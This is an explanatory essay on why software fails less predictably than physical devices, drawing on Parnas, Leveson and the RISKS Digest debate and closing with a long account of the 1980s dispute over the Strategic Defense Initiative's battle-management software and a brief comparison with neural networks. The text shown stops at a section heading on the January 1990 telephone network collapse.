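# Why software does not fail within predictable limits as physical devices do, and whether neural networks differ

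## How physical devices fail, and what changes with discrete states

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often and how badly computer programs fail. Much of the debate in the field compares software with the products of older branches. Engineers who design bridges, valves or electrical circuits test a modest number of cases, calculate the rest, add a safety margin, and usually get something that works. In the 1980s, as computers took over functions in weapons, aircraft and medical machines, several computer scientists argued that this approach does not work for programs. A program can pass thousands of tests and then fail on a case that looks just like the ones it passed, and the damage can be far out of proportion to the mistake that caused it.

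Neural networks have reopened the argument about whether software fails less predictably than physical devices. Their behavior comes from numbers fitted to data, and their arithmetic resembles the physics of a beam more than it resembles an ordinary program. Whether that makes them easier to predict than ordinary programs depends on why a beam is predictable.

### A beam, a fuse and a warhead

If a steel beam resting on two supports sags 2 mm under a 1-tonne weight hung from its middle and 4 mm under 2 tonnes, engineers can infer that it will sag 3 mm under 1.5 tonnes without testing that load. Inferring behavior at an untested point from tests on either side of it is called interpolation. It works here because the beam is in its elastic range, where the steel springs back after the load is removed and the sag is proportional to the load.

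The engineer is relying partly on continuity here. In a continuous system, a small enough change in input always produces a small change in output. Adding a grain of sand to the weight, for example, changes the sag by less than anyone could measure. Continuity alone rules out a sudden jump but still allows a steep spike between the two tests, where the sag climbs to 50 mm at some load near 1.5 tonnes and then comes back down.

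A sensitivity bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit change of input, excludes the spike. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz bound and write it as |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|, where f(x) is the output for input x and L is the bound. For this beam L is 2 mm per tonne. Suppose the engineer is less sure of the steel and can promise only that L is at most 3 mm per tonne. The beam sagged 2 mm at 1 tonne and 4 mm at 2 tonnes, so its sag at 1.5 tonnes must be within 1.5 mm of both figures, which means between 2.5 and 3.5 mm. Two tests and a cautious bound therefore give the sag to within half a millimetre.

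The same reasoning shows how many tests are enough. If tests are a third of a tonne apart, every load is within a sixth of a tonne of a tested one, so no prediction is off by more than half a millimetre. Thirty-one tests cover the range from 0 to 10 tonnes, even though it contains infinitely many loads.

At some load, a beam leaves its elastic range and starts to bend permanently. If that happens at 10 tonnes and the engineer allows at most 4, the beam's safety factor is 2.5, which is the failure load divided by the largest permitted load. This margin allows for poor steel, rough arithmetic and users who overload the beam. It works only because a lighter load is safer than a heavier one, so the engineer knows that lowering the limit reduces the risk.

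Some devices are also predictable when they fail. A fuse, for example, is a short, thin wire that carries all the current in a circuit. The heat in the wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces four times the heat, and at some point the wire melts and the current stops. A fuse may blow unnecessarily and put the lights out, or blow too late if it has the wrong rating. But it can fail in only a few ways, and the properties of the metal determine them. A natural failure limit is a limit that physics sets on how a device can fail or on how much harm the failure can do. The beam has one too. If it drops 1.5 tonnes onto a floor 3 metres below, the impact releases about 44 kilojoules, the weight times the height, and no flaw in the steel can increase that energy.

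Designers of nuclear warheads have based a safety principle on this. A "weak link" is a part that detonation requires and that is meant to fail irreversibly in a fire before the barriers to detonation do. The heat in a burning aircraft may well ruin the barriers eventually, but by then the warhead no longer works. Which part fails first depends on the materials, so a laboratory can measure it using a furnace.

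The weak link is part of a wider approach, which Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, sums up as isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, carried out with simple mechanical parts. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about forty years, points out that the accidents at Thule in Greenland and Palomares in Spain caused no nuclear explosion, and that the designers kept software out of this part of the weapon. A handful of accidents is weak evidence that the probability of a nuclear explosion is very low, so most of the confidence has to come from the simplicity of the parts.

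### Parnas's classification

David Parnas gave the best-known account of why programs do not fail within predictable limits. Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the American missile-defense program. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) sorts engineering products by the kind of states they can be in.

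Continuous systems, which he also calls analog, have parts with infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe them well. He wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes of input cause "correspondingly small changes" of output. This is a bound on sensitivity, which is a stronger condition than continuity, and the difference matters a good deal for neural networks, though hardly at all for steel.

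Discrete-state systems move between separate states, and their designers ensure that what happens in between does not matter. Examples include a light switch and a bank of relays in an old telephone exchange. Hybrid systems combine discrete states with continuous behavior. Parnas's example is a circuit with diodes, which have a few distinct operating states and behave continuously within each.

Before computers, engineers had a method for each kind of system. For a continuous system, they calculated, and tested to make sure the parts stayed within their operating range. A discrete-state system had few enough states that they could try them all. For a hybrid, they listed the discrete states and did the continuous mathematics separately for each.

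A thermostat shows how well the last method can work. Mayo (2017), in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, describes one that checks an object's temperature at regular intervals, adds a fixed pulse of heat if the object is too cold, and otherwise does nothing. In an illustrative case, the threshold is 20 degrees above the surroundings, a pulse adds 3 degrees, and the object loses a tenth of its extra warmth between checks. No physical device can make a perfectly sharp decision, so within half a degree of the threshold this one may deliver a full pulse, part of one, or none. The hottest case is a full pulse at 20.5 degrees, which gives 23.5. The coldest is no pulse at 19.5, after which the object cools to 17.55. An object that starts between those two temperatures therefore stays between them, even though the thermostat makes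 an abrupt yes-or-no choice at every step. Mayo gives a general proof, which he and his colleagues also checked by machine.

Digital computers broke the old arrangement. They were, Parnas wrote, the first discrete-state systems with very large numbers of states.

### Counting the states

Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, each stored as 32 bits (0s or 1s). Each number can have 2³² values, a little over 4 billion, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tries a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

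That count applies to a program that keeps nothing in memory between runs. Most programs do keep something, so the same input can give different results on different occasions. The relevant count is then the size of the state space, the set of all states a system can be in, including its stored data as well as its inputs. N bits have 2ᴺ possible settings, as Mayo notes, so a kilobyte of stored data has about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Programs never reach most of these settings, and many of those they do reach make no difference, so such figures overstate the problem, but the number that matter is still far too large to test completely. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson estimates that her model of the logic in TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on nearly all American airliners, has about 10⁴⁰ states, which is roughly the number of settings of 133 bits, or less than seventeen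 bytes.

Computer hardware has just as many states, yet people trust it. Parnas attributes this to repetition. Manufacturers can only build a chip by making many copies of very small units, and an engineer can test one such unit completely. For example, a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers must handle the same 2⁶⁴ pairs as the program above, but it can consist of 32 copies of one cell. Each cell adds two binary digits and a carry from its neighbor, which makes eight cases. Checking those eight cases and the wiring between cells is enough to show that the design is right for every pair. Parnas says that design errors in hardware do occur, mostly in the parts that do not repeat.

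Programs consist almost entirely of such parts. A programmer who needs the same operation a thousand times writes it once and calls it a thousand times, so the text of a program seldom needs to repeat. Dividing it into small modules helps, because a person can analyze each one fully, but the modules differ from one another and the difficulty shifts to how they interact. Parnas thought that better technology would not remove this difference between software and hardware.

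### Three claims

A large number of possible cases is a problem for testing only when the tested cases give no information about their neighbors. Thirty-one tests were enough for the beam, even though it had infinitely many possible loads.

To see how that happens, suppose a programmer stores the behavior of the beam in a table, with one entry for every kilogram from 0 to 10,000, and types 30 instead of 3 at 1,500 kg. The typing error is a fault, which means a defect in the design or code. The wrong answer that comes out at 1,500 kg is a failure, the wrong behavior that a fault causes. Tests at 1,499 and 1,501 kg both pass, and nothing about them hints at what lies between. A beam of the wrong alloy, by contrast, sags by the wrong amount under every load, so that almost any test exposes it. (Not every physical defect is so obliging. A small crack can stay out of sight until it has grown.)

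The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows the same abruptness in a real machine, where brief noise in the input caused the largest possible change in output. According to Leveson, the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The onboard software interpreted these signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down while the craft was still in the air.

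Critics of software in weapons and safety systems have made three claims out of this material, often without separating them:

- *Too many states.* A program has so many possible states that tests can reach only a tiny share of them.
- *No interpolation.* Correct behavior in two tested cases is no ground for inferring correct behavior in a case between them.
- *No natural failure limit.* Nothing in a program limits what a failure can do, in the way that melting metal limits the failure of a fuse.

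The claims about the number of states and about failure limits can be true or false independently. Having many states does little harm if testers can interpolate between the ones they test. Whether failures stay within predictable limits does not depend on the number of states. A program that opens or closes the gate of a dam may have only two states, which somebody can test in a minute, but the effect of opening the gate at the wrong time depends on how much water is behind it.

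Software does harm only through the physical devices it controls, such as a motor, valve or missile. A fuse in a motor's power supply caps the current whatever the program commands. Engineers can therefore add a natural failure limit to a system that software controls, but they can also remove one without quite noticing when they replace a physical part with code that does the same job in normal operation.

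Some researchers think interpolation can work for software too. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* argues that mathematical notions of continuity are relevant to programs, despite the long-held belief that physical systems are continuous and software is not. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combine tests with an analysis of whether a program is monotonic, which in the simplest case means that its output never falls when its input rises. If someone has proved that the beam program is monotonic in this sense, then tests that give 2 mm at 1,000 kg and 4 mm at 2,000 kg guarantee that every load in between gives 2 to 4 mm. The table with the typing error would fail this analysis because its values jump to 30 and then drop back. Mayo suggests, more speculatively, that new ways of programming could build in enough "smoothness" for tests to support conclusions about untested inputs.

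These proposals weaken the claim, though perhaps less than they appear to. An engineer who interpolates between two tests of the beam also relies on the law of elasticity, which holds for all steel and which other people established long ago. A programmer who wants to interpolate has to prove a fact of the same kind about one particular program, and prove it again after the next change to the code. In 1985 Parnas thought that the logical tools for such proofs were far from coping with even small systems. That part of his argument has held up least well, since by 2017 Mayo could describe automated reasoning about all the possible behaviors of a model as widely used in industry, although it still runs into trouble as systems grow. A more defensible claim, then, is that tests of a program permit no interpolation unless someone has also proved something about the code.

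### Why programs grow complicated

None of this would matter much if programs stayed small. Leveson attributes their growth to the lack of physical constraints. In a mechanical design, every added connection needs parts such as rods or brackets, which add weight and take up space, and eventually the designer cannot fit any more in. This limits complexity without anyone having to set a limit. Software has no such constraint, so people have to impose their own, and she thinks they are bad at it. A complicated program is at least as easy to write as a clean one. She calls this the "curse of flexibility" and adds that engineers use computers largely to get rid of physical constraints.

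The lack of physical constraints also affects how programs fail. Physical parts obey gravity and friction whether or not the designer thought about them, whereas a program accounts for them only if somebody wrote them in. Leveson describes an aircraft whose weapons computer kept the load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks in a suitable order. It did so even when the aircraft was upside down, so the bomb or tank dented the wing and rolled off. In another of Leveson's cases, a test pilot commanded an F-16 to raise its landing gear while it was standing on the runway. The computer raised the gear because nobody had required the software to check first whether there was weight on the wheels.

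The software in both cases did what its specification required. Leveson holds that almost all accidents involving software come from wrong or incomplete requirements, and that coding errors are a minor cause. If she is right, the large number of states is only part of the problem. A tester who spent 585 years comparing every output of the weapons computer with its specification would have found nothing wrong. Nobody had asked about flying upside down, and the more situations a system can get into, the more such questions people can forget to ask.

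### The objection from bridges and analog circuits

Physical devices also fail in unexpected ways, and anyone who calls them predictable has to explain those failures. Engineers debated this in September 1990 in RISKS Digest, a moderated online forum on the dangers of computers. One participant had written that the range of catastrophic effects was inherently greater in digital systems than in analog ones. Peter da Silva replied with the Tacoma Narrows bridge as a counterexample.

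That bridge, in Washington State, twisted itself apart in a moderate wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. Nobody had overloaded it. The moving deck drew energy from a steady wind, so each twist made the next one stronger. Teachers often describe the collapse less exactly as a case of resonance, in which a vibration grows because small pushes arrive in time with it. Under either explanation, engineers would have learned nothing about this failure by testing the bridge under heavier and heavier traffic.

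Martin Ewing, of Yale, made the case for electronics in the same issue. He wrote that analog controls suffer from drifting temperatures, poor calibration, noise and "latch-up", in which a circuit sticks at one extreme. A single failed component can change the output as drastically as a digital failure can. He thought the safest controls were passive ones, such as a reactor that becomes less reactive as it heats up, which is a natural failure limit.

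Buckling is an older example than either. A slender column shortens very slightly in proportion to the load on it, until at a certain load it bows sideways and collapses. Interpolating between two loads below that point works, but extending the same straight line a little past it gives a wrong prediction that can get someone killed.

These examples refute the broad claim that physical devices are continuous, but Parnas made a narrower claim. His "no hidden surprises" applies to parts that stay within their normal operating range, and he leaves it to the engineer to keep them there. A buckled column and a latched-up circuit have both left that range. People can also find the limits of the range. For a column, an eighteenth-century formula gives the critical load, which falls to a quarter when the length doubles, and an ordinary safety factor keeps the actual load well below it. Tacoma Narrows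 is a harder case because its designers did not know that the limit it crossed existed. Later designers learned from it and tested models of new bridges in wind tunnels.

Leveson's post in the same issue of RISKS Digest addressed the wider discussion, but it probably contains the best answer to da Silva and Ewing. She saw no sense in asking whether analog or digital systems are more complex in general, since a designer can carry out the same function simply or absurdly with either. (Her example of an absurd design was Rube Goldberg's pencil sharpener, which depends on a kite and several animals.) She cared about how well engineers can measure reliability. She would rather build a critical system from parts with known failure modes and failure rates than from parts that might fail less or more often, with no way of telling which. Mechanical and analog designs stay in use for decades, during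 which people remove the errors and learn the rates. Unexpected failures still occur in them occasionally, but she answered that objection with "Sure, so what?" because she considered the alternatives worse.

She added that wear is easier to guard against than a mistake in the design. A second pump will usually still be running when the first wears out, but a second copy of a program has all the same faults as the first. Later evidence from nuclear power fits this. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) found some design problems in the industry's analog control systems, but identified aging as the main concern with their long use.

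Henry Spencer, of the University of Toronto, raised a different objection in the following day's issue of RISKS Digest (1990). He was replying to a claim that nobody would attempt systems as complex as modern digital ones with analog engineering alone, and he said that people already had. Concorde's engine computers were analog, and so was the fly-by-wire system with which the Avro Arrow, a Canadian interceptor, flew at twice the speed of sound in 1958. He believed that the US Navy's old battleships still aimed their guns with the original mechanical computers. Spencer argued that some jobs need a complex system, and that people will build it with whatever technology is available. He did not consider it a virtue that analog circuits encourage simplicity, because they do so only by making even simple things harder to design, test and maintain.

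His examples show that nature's limit on complexity is looser than Leveson's account suggests, but they also show that the limit has an effect. He reports that each setting in Concorde's engine computers affected the others, so readjusting them was a long and difficult chore. Such a chore gives a designer a reason to stop adding settings. A programmer who adds one more feature faces no comparable difficulty at the time.

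By the end of the exchange, the contrast between physical devices and software had become narrower and easier to defend. Both can change behavior abruptly, but with a familiar physical device, engineers usually know where the abrupt changes occur and how often parts fail, because many people have used similar devices for a long time. That advantage comes partly from physics and partly from long use. Engineers therefore have less of it with a bridge of a radically new shape, and more of it with a program that has run unchanged for thirty years under the same conditions than with one written last month.

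### What a learned network is

A learned network is a neural network whose behavior comes from weights fitted to data, not from written rules. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products in various combinations, applies a simple function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs for a large set of examples are mostly right. Apart from the rounding that every computer does, this calculation is continuous. A typical network of this kind even has a sensitivity bound over any limited range of inputs, while the table with the typing error had no useful equivalent. But the bound may be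 far too large to help. If each of twenty layers can at most double a difference, the bound allows the whole network to magnify it about a million times. Testing at spaced points, as with the beam, is also impractical, since a grey picture of 100 by 100 dots has 10,000 inputs, and trying only a dark and a light value for each would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests. Many networks also end in a discrete choice. A network that sorts photographs computes a score for every label and reports the label with the highest score. If "dog" scores 0.501 and "cat" scores 0.499, the network reports "dog", and a change to the picture too small to see may be enough to switch the answer to "cat".

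## The dispute over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, studied satellites and ground-based rockets that would shoot down Soviet missiles headed for the United States. It became the most public test of the argument about software, because everyone involved agreed that computers would have to control the battle.

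The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of a panel that advised the program on computing, describes a missile's flight in stages. The engines burn for several minutes, during which the missile is large, fragile and easy to see. It then releases a small vehicle called a bus, which sends about ten warheads on slightly different paths, along with any decoys. The warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they reach the atmosphere, the light decoys slow down and can be told apart from the warheads, but by then the defense may have as little as 40 seconds left.

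In that time the "battle-management" software would have to warn of the attack and work out where each missile had come from and where it was going. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, control the weapons, and check whether each shot had worked. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, it would have to handle thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. A 1983 government study estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of instructions, and some analysts later raised the estimate to more than 40 million. The Navy's Aegis ship-defense system, which was large for its time, had about 2 million instructions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study ordered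 by Congress.

Parnas resigned from the panel on battle-management computing on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he wrote that he had not previously objected to defense research. But he concluded that nobody could build software for this system that anyone had good reason to trust. Some colleagues told him privately that they agreed but wanted the program to continue because it might pay for good research, an idea he attacked in one of the essays. The panel continued without him and became the Eastport Study Group.

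### What the software had to cope with

Parnas listed six properties of the battle-management software and drew a consequence from each:

1. It must recognize and track targets whose behavior nobody can know for certain before the battle. Programmers choose their recognition methods and noise filters to suit the target, so an enemy who changes the target on the day may defeat them.
2. It must run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons that is itself under attack. Nobody can say beforehand which parts will still be working.
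3. Nobody can test it under realistic conditions. Even small changes to the software of a military aircraft go through ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still turn up in combat.
4. The battle will be too short for people to intervene or make repairs. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.
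5. It must meet strict deadlines, but the amount of computing depends on the attack. Engineers usually plan such a schedule around the worst case, and here they could not work out what the worst case was.
6. It must join together many sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, which different teams would go on changing for years.

He had tried the best available remedies himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild a working Navy program with the methods that academics recommended, such as writing precise specifications and dividing the program into modules that hide their inner workings from one another. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He reported that the methods reduced errors but did not remove the need for testing. They also depended on experience with similar systems, and no system similar to the proposed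 missile defense existed. He wrote that he could not build the missile defense software even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect another twenty years of research to change that.

### Three proposed ways around testing

An imperfect system may still be useful if it is "fail-soft", meaning that it keeps working at reduced performance when parts of it break. Parnas had seen this succeed only where four conditions held, and he thought that SDI met none of them. Past experience had to show which failures were likely, component failures had to be rare and statistically independent, the system had to have spare capacity, and it had to be able to miss a deadline without lasting harm.

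The independence condition probably matters most. Suppose a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the battle and an identical one stands by to replace it. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But the spare helps much less if a single nuclear explosion can disable both, and an intelligent enemy will look for a way to do that.

Fail-soft designs also make software more complicated. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of the space shuttle, which used four identical computers that voted on critical calculations, plus a fifth that ran a different program as a backup. On an early launch attempt, the countdown stopped 20 minutes before lift-off because the backup could not synchronize with the other four. The Eastport Study Group instead pointed out that the shuttle had never had an error in the part of its software that was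 critical for going up and coming down. Both observations are fair, but the response to a missile attack cannot be put off for a day as a shuttle launch can.

Mathematical proof was another possibility, since a proof can cover every state of a program at once. But the proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. He also had two objections that applied to programs of any size. First, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. Second, the software had to work even after the enemy had destroyed some of its equipment. In twenty years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. Proof has since become a practical tool in industry,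 as Mayo reported, though it is still hard to apply to large systems. As of June 1987, the SDI program itself had spent, committed or expected soon to commit about $276 million to battle management. The Office of Technology Assessment traced only $4.6 million of that to methods for proving programs correct.

Some people hoped that artificial intelligence would help. Parnas replied that the term covered two things. It could mean any program for solving problems that used to require human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no common technique in it that others could borrow. It could also mean rule-based programming, in which researchers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. He considered this dangerous. The rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, so developers added another whenever they found a case the program got wrong.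 As a result, he wrote, "one never knows when the program will fail." Everyone cited the success of a program that chose the parts for VAX computers, but he had recently read that it had become a nightmare to maintain.

This objection is mainly about how well anyone understands the program, rather than about discrete states. Much of it would also apply to a learned network, which developers improve by trial and error too. Parnas also objected that a rule-based system for SDI would have no experts to draw on, because nobody could reliably tell by looking at objects in space which were warheads. A learned network would not need an expert to state the rules, but it would need examples, and the United States was unlikely to get samples of the decoys the Soviet Union planned to use.

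### How much depends on discrete states

Parnas's case against SDI depends only partly on his famous argument that software is unreliable because it has a vast number of discrete states. He wrote that the system's technical characteristics would make it harder than earlier systems "independent of size", and most of the six properties he listed would be just as troubling in a machine with no software.

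If engineers could build the whole defense as a continuous system with a proven sensitivity bound, they could limit how much its performance would fall in an attack larger than those they had tested. The Office of Technology Assessment defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what was expected, a figure it admitted was arbitrary. By that definition, a system meant to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. Suppose the defense stops all of 1,000 warheads in a test. To fail catastrophically against 10,000, its success rate would have to drop by 90 percentage points as the attack grew by 9,000 warheads, an average of 10 points per extra thousand. If someone had proved that the rate could never drop by more than 5 points per thousand, the defense would stop at least 55 percent of the larger attack. An ordinary program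 comes with no such guarantee, and might handle 4,000 warheads perfectly but stop working at 4,097 because a table in its memory was full.

The bound holds only if nothing changes except the number of warheads, and the enemy would change other things too. Suppose the defense recognizes warheads because they cool more slowly in space than light decoys do. If the enemy puts a small heater in every decoy, the sensors give the same readings for both, so a continuous system has to give the same answer for both. More tests with the old decoys would not have revealed the problem.

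A continuous defense system would also be no easier to test or repair than software. Continuous systems are predictable only within their normal operating range, and an attacker would do everything possible to push the defense out of that range. If it failed, engineers would have no more time to fix it than programmers would have to fix software.

The other properties depend on the nature of software to different degrees. Smooth calculations would not help predict how many sensors will survive. They would also do little to help with deadlines, since an interceptor that gets its orders after the bus has released its warheads has missed the best moment, however gradual the delay. Discrete states make both problems worse, because a missing message or a late result can send a program down an untested path. The last property, the system's size and constant changes, depends most on the nature of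 software. A slightly different steel part usually makes a slightly different structure, but a one-line change in one team's module can stop another team's module from working.

SDI is therefore weaker evidence about software in general than it is often taken to be. It strongly supports a narrower claim, that nobody can justifiably trust a complex system that has to work the first time against an opponent who is free to change the problem. The claim that software has no natural failure limit applies only partly to SDI. According to the Eastport Study Group, none of the proposed space-based weapons could have damaged anything on the Earth's surface, so physics would have limited the direct harm from a weapon that fired by mistake, though it might still have destroyed a satellite or a shuttle. Physics set no comparable limit on the harm from failing to fire, which depended on the number of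 incoming warheads.

### The Eastport group's alternative

The Eastport Study Group met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and agreed with Parnas on many points. It assumed that software of this size would contain errors. It warned against expecting a "magic bullet" from automatic programming, proof or artificial intelligence, and wrote that software technology was pressing against inflexible limits. But it concluded that the battle-management software could be built with technology that might be available within the next several years, if the designers chose the rest of the system to suit the software.

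The contractors had instead been designing the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as an extra that would make up less than 5 percent of the cost. Their designs also assumed that every part of the system would coordinate closely, working from one shared picture of the battle. The group thought the software for this might be impossible to build at any price.

The study group proposed a looser arrangement, modeled on a military chain of command. Satellites near one another would form a battle group and share sensor readings perhaps every hundredth of a second. The battle group would send its commanders a summary only about once a second, since events thousands of kilometres away make no immediate difference to it. While the missiles' engines were burning, each weapon platform would choose its own targets from local data. The platforms would therefore fire twice at some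 missiles and not at all at others. The study group estimated that the defense would need about 20 percent more shots than with perfect coordination, which it considered well worth accepting for simpler software.

Making battle groups independent of one another could greatly reduce the testing they need, without any advance in software engineering. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that if one component has N states and another has M, the two together have N times M. Likewise, if engineers ran R tests on one and T tests on the other, trying every combination would take R times T tests. Suppose there are ten battle groups with 1,000 states each (a real one would have far more). If every group can affect every other, the whole has 1,000¹⁰ states, or 10³⁰. If no group can affect another, testers can examine each one separately, and the states add up to only 10,000.

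The Eastport Study Group compared this with the way planners already judged nuclear missiles. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 percent of such missiles to be on target in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The comparison works well for physical faults such as worn valves and bad welds. If 400 weapon platforms each have an 80 percent chance of working and fail independently, about 320 will work, and almost always between 296 and 344. But if they all run the same program and its fault appears only in a real attack, they may all fail together. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many redundant parts at once. The average could still be 320, but with an 80 percent chance that all 400 work and a 20 percent chance that none do.

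The group recommended that different companies supply the platforms, with different hardware and software, so that an error in one would be unlikely to recur in the others. It also asked for research into whether programmers who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. Even if they do not, they would all be working from the same intelligence reports about Soviet decoys, so an error in those reports could affect every platform.

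The estimate of 20 percent is hard to assess. If 1,000 weapons each picked one of 1,000 missiles at random, about 370 missiles would not be shot at, so the platforms must have had a way to spread their shots, such as firing at the nearest missile or firing in several rounds. The group called its analysis preliminary, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had made the analysis or its assumptions available. The office added that battle managers that exchange no tracking data have to track more objects and identify decoys for themselves. Exchanging only a little data would not help much, because the procedures for exchanging a little reliably are about as complicated as those for exchanging a lot.

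Coordination is worth much more than 20 percent at another stage of the battle. The office describes a case in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them to warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the 500 targets that face a single warhead, it has 500 interceptors left, enough to save another 166 targets. This more than doubles the number of surviving targets, but the defense needs information about the whole attack to do it.

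The Eastport Study Group wanted to keep this kind of coordination while the warheads were coasting through space. It conceded that the coordinating software would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. Its proposal therefore made part of the system much easier to test, but testing remained difficult in a part where good software could save hundreds of targets.

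The group also made a smaller suggestion for reducing abrupt failures. Programs could attach a margin of error to important numbers and pass it on with them. If the sensors report 600 launches, give or take 400, the software should flag a possible sensor fault. If they report 600, give or take 4, several independent readings must agree, and a decision to activate the defense has a much better basis. A single wrong reading would then lower confidence in the result, whereas in an ordinary program it might reverse the decision. This removes some of the abrupt changes in the software's behavior, though it does not make the software continuous.

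The two sides also judged the software against different goals. Adams reports that Parnas took Reagan's words literally, so that success meant making nuclear missiles useless, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, regarded any progress toward a defense as a major accomplishment. The organization that ran SDI wanted its first version to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and had never promised to stop every warhead. Software that might stop half the warheads in one attack and none in another is hopeless for protecting cities, but it might be good enough to create that doubt.

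### The Office of Technology Assessment's study

When Congress asked for an independent opinion, the Office of Technology Assessment put people from both sides on its advisory panel, including Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had done much of the work of compiling the Eastport report. Its study, released in May 1988, is the most careful document of the dispute, although the Defense Department blocked publication of the last three chapters, which covered what an enemy could do to defeat the system.

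Supporters of SDI cited two kinds of precedent. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told a Senate subcommittee that comparable ground-based systems, above all the public telephone network, had already demonstrated most if not all of the essential features. The program's officials said that the armed forces had deployed two weapons, the Minuteman missile and Aegis, without testing either as a complete system.

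When the Navy tested Aegis at sea aboard the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, it fired 20 target missiles under simulated battle conditions. Some flew at the same time, so the trial covered fewer than 20 separate situations. It still exposed several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix. That is a good argument for realistic trials, but SDI could not have had one on nearly the necessary scale.

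Safeguard was a closer relative. This American missile defense of the 1970s was designed to protect a small area, and its tests consisted of firing one or two missiles at a time toward an installation on Kwajalein, in the Pacific. The office drew up a list of characteristics that dependable large systems tend to have and checked both projects against it:

| Characteristic | SDI | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
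| Extensive use and abuse | No | No |
| Predictable environment | No | No |
| Low cost of a failure | No | No |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes |
| Disciplined development | Unknown | Yes |

(It also listed simplicity of design, which nobody could judge for SDI because there was no design yet.)

The systems that led to Safeguard began with the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually helped to shoot down 90 percent of the V-1 flying bombs it engaged. A series of Nike missile systems followed, each usually changing the mission somewhat and replacing one or two components. SDI could have learned from these systems how to stop warheads near their targets, but nobody had any experience of stopping missiles while their engines were still burning. Safeguard's radars could tell a warhead from an aircraft, a satellite,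 a meteor or the northern lights, but they were not designed for the kinds of decoy that people expected by the 1990s.

The "Yes" answers mean only that Safeguard's engineers had grounds for confidence that the SDI engineers would not have had. They do not prove that Safeguard worked, because it was never used in battle and, like SDI, it lacked the three advantages at the top of the table.

Stable requirements matter because changing a program can introduce errors. Adams cites analysts who put the chance of introducing a new error while removing an old one at between 5 and 50 percent. If the chance is p, each original error leads to 1/(1 − p) repairs on average, since some repairs need repairing themselves. That is about 1.05 repairs at the low end and 2 at the high end, which is manageable. As a program ages and fewer people understand it, the number of new errors per repair can reach one,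 and then the work never ends. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that complex systems reach a point where changes add more errors than they remove, and that developers then have to start again. The Navy's Naval Tactical Data System, which dated from the early 1960s, had been through at least five major rewrites. For SDI, the Soviet Union would have partly determined how often the software changed, because every new decoy or tactic would have required new software, and every change would have reduced the value of earlier tests.

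The office's view was much closer to Parnas's than to that of the program's supporters. It found a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically in its first, and presumably only, battle. It thought the software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and expected little help from software engineering in the foreseeable future. It did not give a figure for the probability of catastrophic failure and argued that nobody could, since there was no sound way to measure the dependability of such software without using it in a war. SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible.

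The study left open one argument for relying on the software. A future president and Congress might decide to trust software that had passed every test available in peacetime, because its real purpose was to deter an attack. Soviet planners would have known no better than the Americans whether it would work, and they might have been unwilling to risk attacking. If so, the software would have deterred an attack without anyone learning whether it could stop a missile. The United States never deployed the system, so the prediction of catastrophic failure also remains untested.

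## The telephone network and its collapse in January 1990

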